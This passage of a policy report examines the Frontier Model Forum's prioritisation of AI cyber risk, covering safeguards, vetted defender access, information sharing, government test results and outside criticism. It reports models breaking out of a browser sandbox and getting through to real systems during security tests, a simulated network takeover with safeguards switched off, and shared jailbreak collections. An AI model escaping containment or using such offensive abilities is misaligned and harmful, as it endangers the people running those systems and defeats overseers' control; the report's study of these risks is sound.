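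The February report lists options, and the Forum says it doesn't prescribe an ideal combination. The Forum also says that many of the safeguards need more research to confirm that they work, and it calls for standard stress tests and trials against realistic attacks. Until those exist, a developer can adopt something from every row of the table and still be unable to show that it has reduced the risk enough.

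Safeguards on a model also don't cover copies of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns about outsiders who train their own models on an existing model's outputs without permission. These copies can keep strong coding abilities but little, if any, of the original's safety training. Meserole pointed out to the subcommittee that if someone then releases such a copy openly, malicious users don't have to worry about safeguards at all.

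OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are using the Forum to share information that helps detect unauthorized copying of their models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, which cites Bloomberg. They also have a commercial reason to share it, since US authorities estimate that the copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year.

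### Which defenders get access?

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI for Cyber Defense*, from November 2024, describes how models could sort security alerts, summarise incidents, look for flaws in code and write practice phishing emails for staff training. It cites a trial by Microsoft researchers in which security staff with AI tools resolved incidents faster. It also warns of false alarms and missed threats, and recommends leaving important decisions to people. At the time, developers were still working on agents that could plan and carry out security work on their own.

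By June 2026 such agents were in use. Meserole told the subcommittee that they could increasingly help write and test patches as well as find vulnerabilities. He named Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which offer advanced capabilities to selected defenders, and MDASH, a Microsoft system that uses several models to look for vulnerabilities. The aim is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this advantage a "defender's window" and says it may be temporary.

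Vetted access can partly replace screening. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners, it monitored their use for misuse but didn't block requests, so they could do security work without interruption. Anthropic has since made vetting a standing arrangement. It provides its newer model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted organisations, and security teams can apply for its advanced cyber capabilities through a Cyber Verification Program.

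All of this depends on choosing the right people. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fake credentials or change employers, that a legitimate organisation can have a malicious insider, and that checking everyone by hand is slow. But small organisations may lack the staff to get through stricter checks, and Meserole told the subcommittee that small, under-resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were especially exposed. A vetting process that mainly admits large companies would therefore leave out many of the defenders who most need help. The Forum acknowledges this trade-off but proposes no common standard for resolving it.

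### What the companies tell each other

Under the agreement that all the members signed in March 2025, they can voluntarily share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum:

- flaws in models, including ways of bypassing their safeguards
- threats to models, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access or manipulate them
- capabilities of concern, such as offensive cyber abilities

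The first two headings mainly concern protecting the companies' own models. Only the third covers cyberattacks on other people, and it treats them as something a model might be able to do. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, a report of the attack wouldn't clearly fit under any of the headings, although members could share information about the flaw that allowed it. This gap is odd because the Forum's February report describes information about real misuse as valuable for improving safeguards.

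In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said it was unclear exactly how the Forum's information-sharing agreement was being implemented and used. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gave some details. It reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use cyber and biology requests, along with datasets for testing them. It planned to try sharing information with frontier AI companies that were not members.

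The Forum says some of these resources are too sensitive to publish. That is a good reason to withhold a collection of jailbreaks, but it doesn't explain why the update gives no figures for how much members share. In May 2026 the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gave no example.

That statement comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Under the same document, members may use what they receive through the channel only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or safeguards. The Forum distinguishes this continuing exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a serious event, often because the law requires it, and from incident response, the work of containing the damage. In slides for a workshop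 that month, the Forum said it is not involved in mandatory reporting.

The Forum argues that taking part in information sharing shouldn't trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less if it did. It also thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses that don't qualify as reportable incidents. Both points are plausible, but if a member's model came close to causing a serious cyberattack, its competitors might hear about it without the government or the public finding out.

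## What do outsiders say of the priority and of developers setting it?

Public bodies largely agree with the Forum that cyberattacks deserve priority, and by late 2026 Britain's testers and cyber agency were describing the danger more strongly than the Forum had. The developers' role in setting the priority is more contested. Critics have objected to it since the Forum's launch, although the most detailed criticism is about voluntary commitments in general.

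### Was the advance on trend?

Meserole testified in June 2026 that the newest models' cyber abilities were impressive but continued a long trend. His main evidence was a forecast about programming. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The leading models at the start of the year scored about 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. Meserole also cited a steady run of discoveries, such as the roughly 20 zero-days Google's Big Sleep agent had found by August 2025.

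SWE-bench is an indirect measure of cyber ability, because fixing a bug is different from breaking into a network. The same forecast was far too low for Cybench, a direct measure. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to solve 66% of Cybench by January 2026. Three months later, Mythos Preview had a perfect score on the puzzles Anthropic gave it. The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative, since it left out the gains from letting models think for longer.

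The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also published evidence against the claim in May, a few weeks before the hearing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

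Meserole was right that nobody following the field should have been surprised by models that find serious flaws. But "on trend" describes the direction of progress better than its speed. The claim also supported his advice to Congress to strengthen existing voluntary channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, since a sudden jump in capability would have been a better argument for new institutions.

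### Test results since the testimony

Later models have made the claim harder to defend. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra found two zero-days on its own and broke out of a browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

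On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the institute had built. AISI's earlier networks contained a route planted for an attacker to find, but Zero Energy has none and is better defended. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. AISI called this a rapid advance since April. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as saying the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

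The test had important limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- As in AISI's earlier tests, no security team was watching the network or responding.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.
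- AISI had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. With them on, OpenAI says, Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks.

Even so, the result counters one of the better sceptical arguments from the spring. Bowley (2026) calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would have completed AISI's earlier network attack more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on the harder network, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour.

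Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title contradicts the idea of a smooth trend.

### How attackers are using the models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls this the first publicly documented state-backed campaign in which a frontier model carried out most of the intrusion. The Forum concedes that most developers' frameworks don't discuss such highly skilled attackers.

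Meserole gave the subcommittee further examples. Groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at stages from scouting targets to stealing data. One attacker wrote malware that, while running, used a general-purpose model to generate malicious code. Less skilled criminals were making and selling ransomware with AI's help. Most of these examples came from reports by Google and Anthropic. The companies see misuse of their own models before anyone else, but they choose which cases to publish.

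The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning on 22 June 2026. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says frontier models will fundamentally transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies didn't publish evidence for that timeline. They advised business leaders to take the familiar steps of installing updates faster, replacing old systems and limiting access.

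For several months, attacks didn't rise as the warning implied. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) notes that experts still hadn't seen exploitation grow as fast as the number of flaws being found.

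Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, that the tools gave attackers no new capability, and that basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

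This is good evidence for making cyber a priority, but weaker evidence for the Forum's emphasis on *advanced* threats. The NCSC describes ordinary attacks carried out faster and more often. These resemble the many small uplifts that the Forum's thresholds don't clearly count. More severe attacks may follow, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

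### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

If AI helps defenders more than attackers, restricting it could leave everyone less safe. There is some evidence that it does. Horne said the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform for mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems. Many of the AI-driven attacks are also easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

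Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers will benefit more than defenders, at least in the short term. An attacker can let an agent act freely and accept its mistakes, but a defender who does the same might accidentally shut down a hospital's systems, and automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to run that way. Meserole emphasised getting the tools to defenders first and didn't predict which side would win. He called it an open question which attackers would gain most.

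The two sides are partly talking about different defenders. A large software company can use a model to find a flaw and fix it within days. A small water utility then has to install the fix, perhaps on equipment it can't easily switch off, while attackers study the update to find the flaw. Defenders could gain on average while the weakest of them become less safe. That supports giving cyber threats priority, but also suggests that helping small organisations install fixes may matter as much as making models refuse requests.

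### Fraud and other present harms

Another objection is that a focus on catastrophe distracts from harm that is already happening. The FBI put reported losses from cyber-enabled fraud in 2024 at $13.7 billion. That is more than the estimated cost of NotPetya, even though it includes only losses reported to one country's police in one year. Most of that fraud probably didn't depend on AI, but models can write convincing messages in any language and hold many conversations at once.

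The Forum would presumably reply that it exists to deal with risks that ordinary law enforcement can't handle after the fact. That division of labour is fair if someone else is working on fraud. But the members run many of the models, email services and social networks that fraudsters use, so they are unusually well placed to act. Only Meta has made fraud one of its cyber thresholds.

### What the public lists say about cyber

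Governments had named cyber as a danger from AI before the Forum did. On 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum's launch, seven companies, including all six of its present members, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for risks, including whether the models could help people find and exploit vulnerabilities. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU singled out AI's risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology in the Bletchley Declaration. The Forum announced its cyber workstream nine months later.

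Three later texts have more legal force. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Text | How it covers cyber | Other dangers it lists |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by lowering barriers for attackers or increasing the impact of attacks | CBRN, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
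| California's SB 53 | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | CBRN, other serious crimes by a model acting alone, a model evading control |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Not named, but a model's autonomous conduct counts if it would be a serious crime for a person and causes harm on a similar scale | CBRN |

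New York later amended its act to bring it closer to California's.

The EU's wording is the closest to the Forum's, since it covers both help for human attackers and automated attacks. California's definition is narrower because its cyber clause might not cover an attack with a human in charge, such as a novice following a model's step-by-step advice to shut down a power grid. The Forum treats such "non-expert uplift" as one of its two core thresholds. But California's damage threshold is much lower, at $1 billion compared with the Forum's "tens of billions".

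The EU also lists harmful manipulation, which is not among the Forum's three domains. The lists therefore support the choice of cyber, but they don't show that the Forum's list is complete. They also aren't fully independent of the industry, because the officials and experts who wrote them drew on the companies' published frameworks.

### Criticism of developers setting the priority

When the Forum launched in July 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that the companies were trying to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves. She wanted elected governments to set the limits, and thought talk of machines taking over distracted from problems such as surveillance and data theft. The Guardian quoted Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who feared that governments had already ceded leadership on AI to the private sector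 and called for independent oversight. The Future of Life Institute later complained that outsiders couldn't tell how the Forum's information-sharing agreement worked. All three criticisms were about the Forum itself rather than its cyber priority, which the founders hadn't yet announced when Bender and Rogoyski commented.

Research on regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests, is mostly about AI companies in general. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence. One of the outcomes the experts feared was regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others.

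The dates don't support a simple version of that worry, that the industry invented the cyber threat and persuaded governments to take it seriously. The worry is more plausible for the adversarial copying of models, which costs the Forum's members money. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that no effort to protect critical infrastructure would work unless the country also dealt with such copying. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies may have reached that view by themselves, and the security concern is real, but the episode shows how easily a commercial interest and a public danger can be presented as one issue.

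Independent assessments suggest that developers' influence matters most in the details. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies generally hadn't said how much risk they would tolerate or what level of AI ability would make them pause development. These are failings of the companies' own policies, but the Forum's guidance leaves the same choices to its members.

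### The case for an industry body

The Forum's defenders usually argue that developers know things nobody else does. They can test a model months before its release and watch how people misuse it afterwards. Governments have had patchier access. In spring 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute could use Mythos Preview, but CISA, which helps protect civilian infrastructure, could not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

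An industry body can also move faster than a legislature, which matters when AISI can spend five months building a test that a model passes on its first use. Rivals also need somewhere to share dangerous findings without revealing commercial secrets or breaking competition law. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export rules.

The argument about access is weaker than it looks. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, days before its release, so government testers can see unreleased models when developers let them. These testers also have less reason than developers to play down what they find. Developers also have trouble controlling their own tests. In summer 2026, four of the Forum's members (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had models get through to real systems while undergoing security tests. The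 case for sharing information among rivals is stronger, because government testers can't easily replace that sharing. But a body can pass warnings between companies without deciding which risks come first or how much risk is acceptable.

### How far have governments stepped in?

Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. Anthropic shut down access to both models and called the decision a misunderstanding. It restored access on 1 July.

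CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* says a report by Amazon, another Forum member, persuaded the administration to act against one of the models, Fable 5, so members evidently don't always protect each other. But CyberScoop adds that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what Amazon's report described. By the Forum's own standard of marginal risk, that would have made the report a poor reason to restrict the model, which suggests that governments can set priorities badly too.

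The White House has since asked companies for more outside scrutiny. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027. Until then, it's unclear what standards an auditor would use to check a company's cyber thresholds.

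Two of those six companies, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI, the developer of Grok), are outside the Forum. The Chinese developers of the leading open models are also outside it, and anyone can download those models and run them without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart also assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Government testers can therefore examine models that the Forum's agreements don't cover, but neither they nor the Forum can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.
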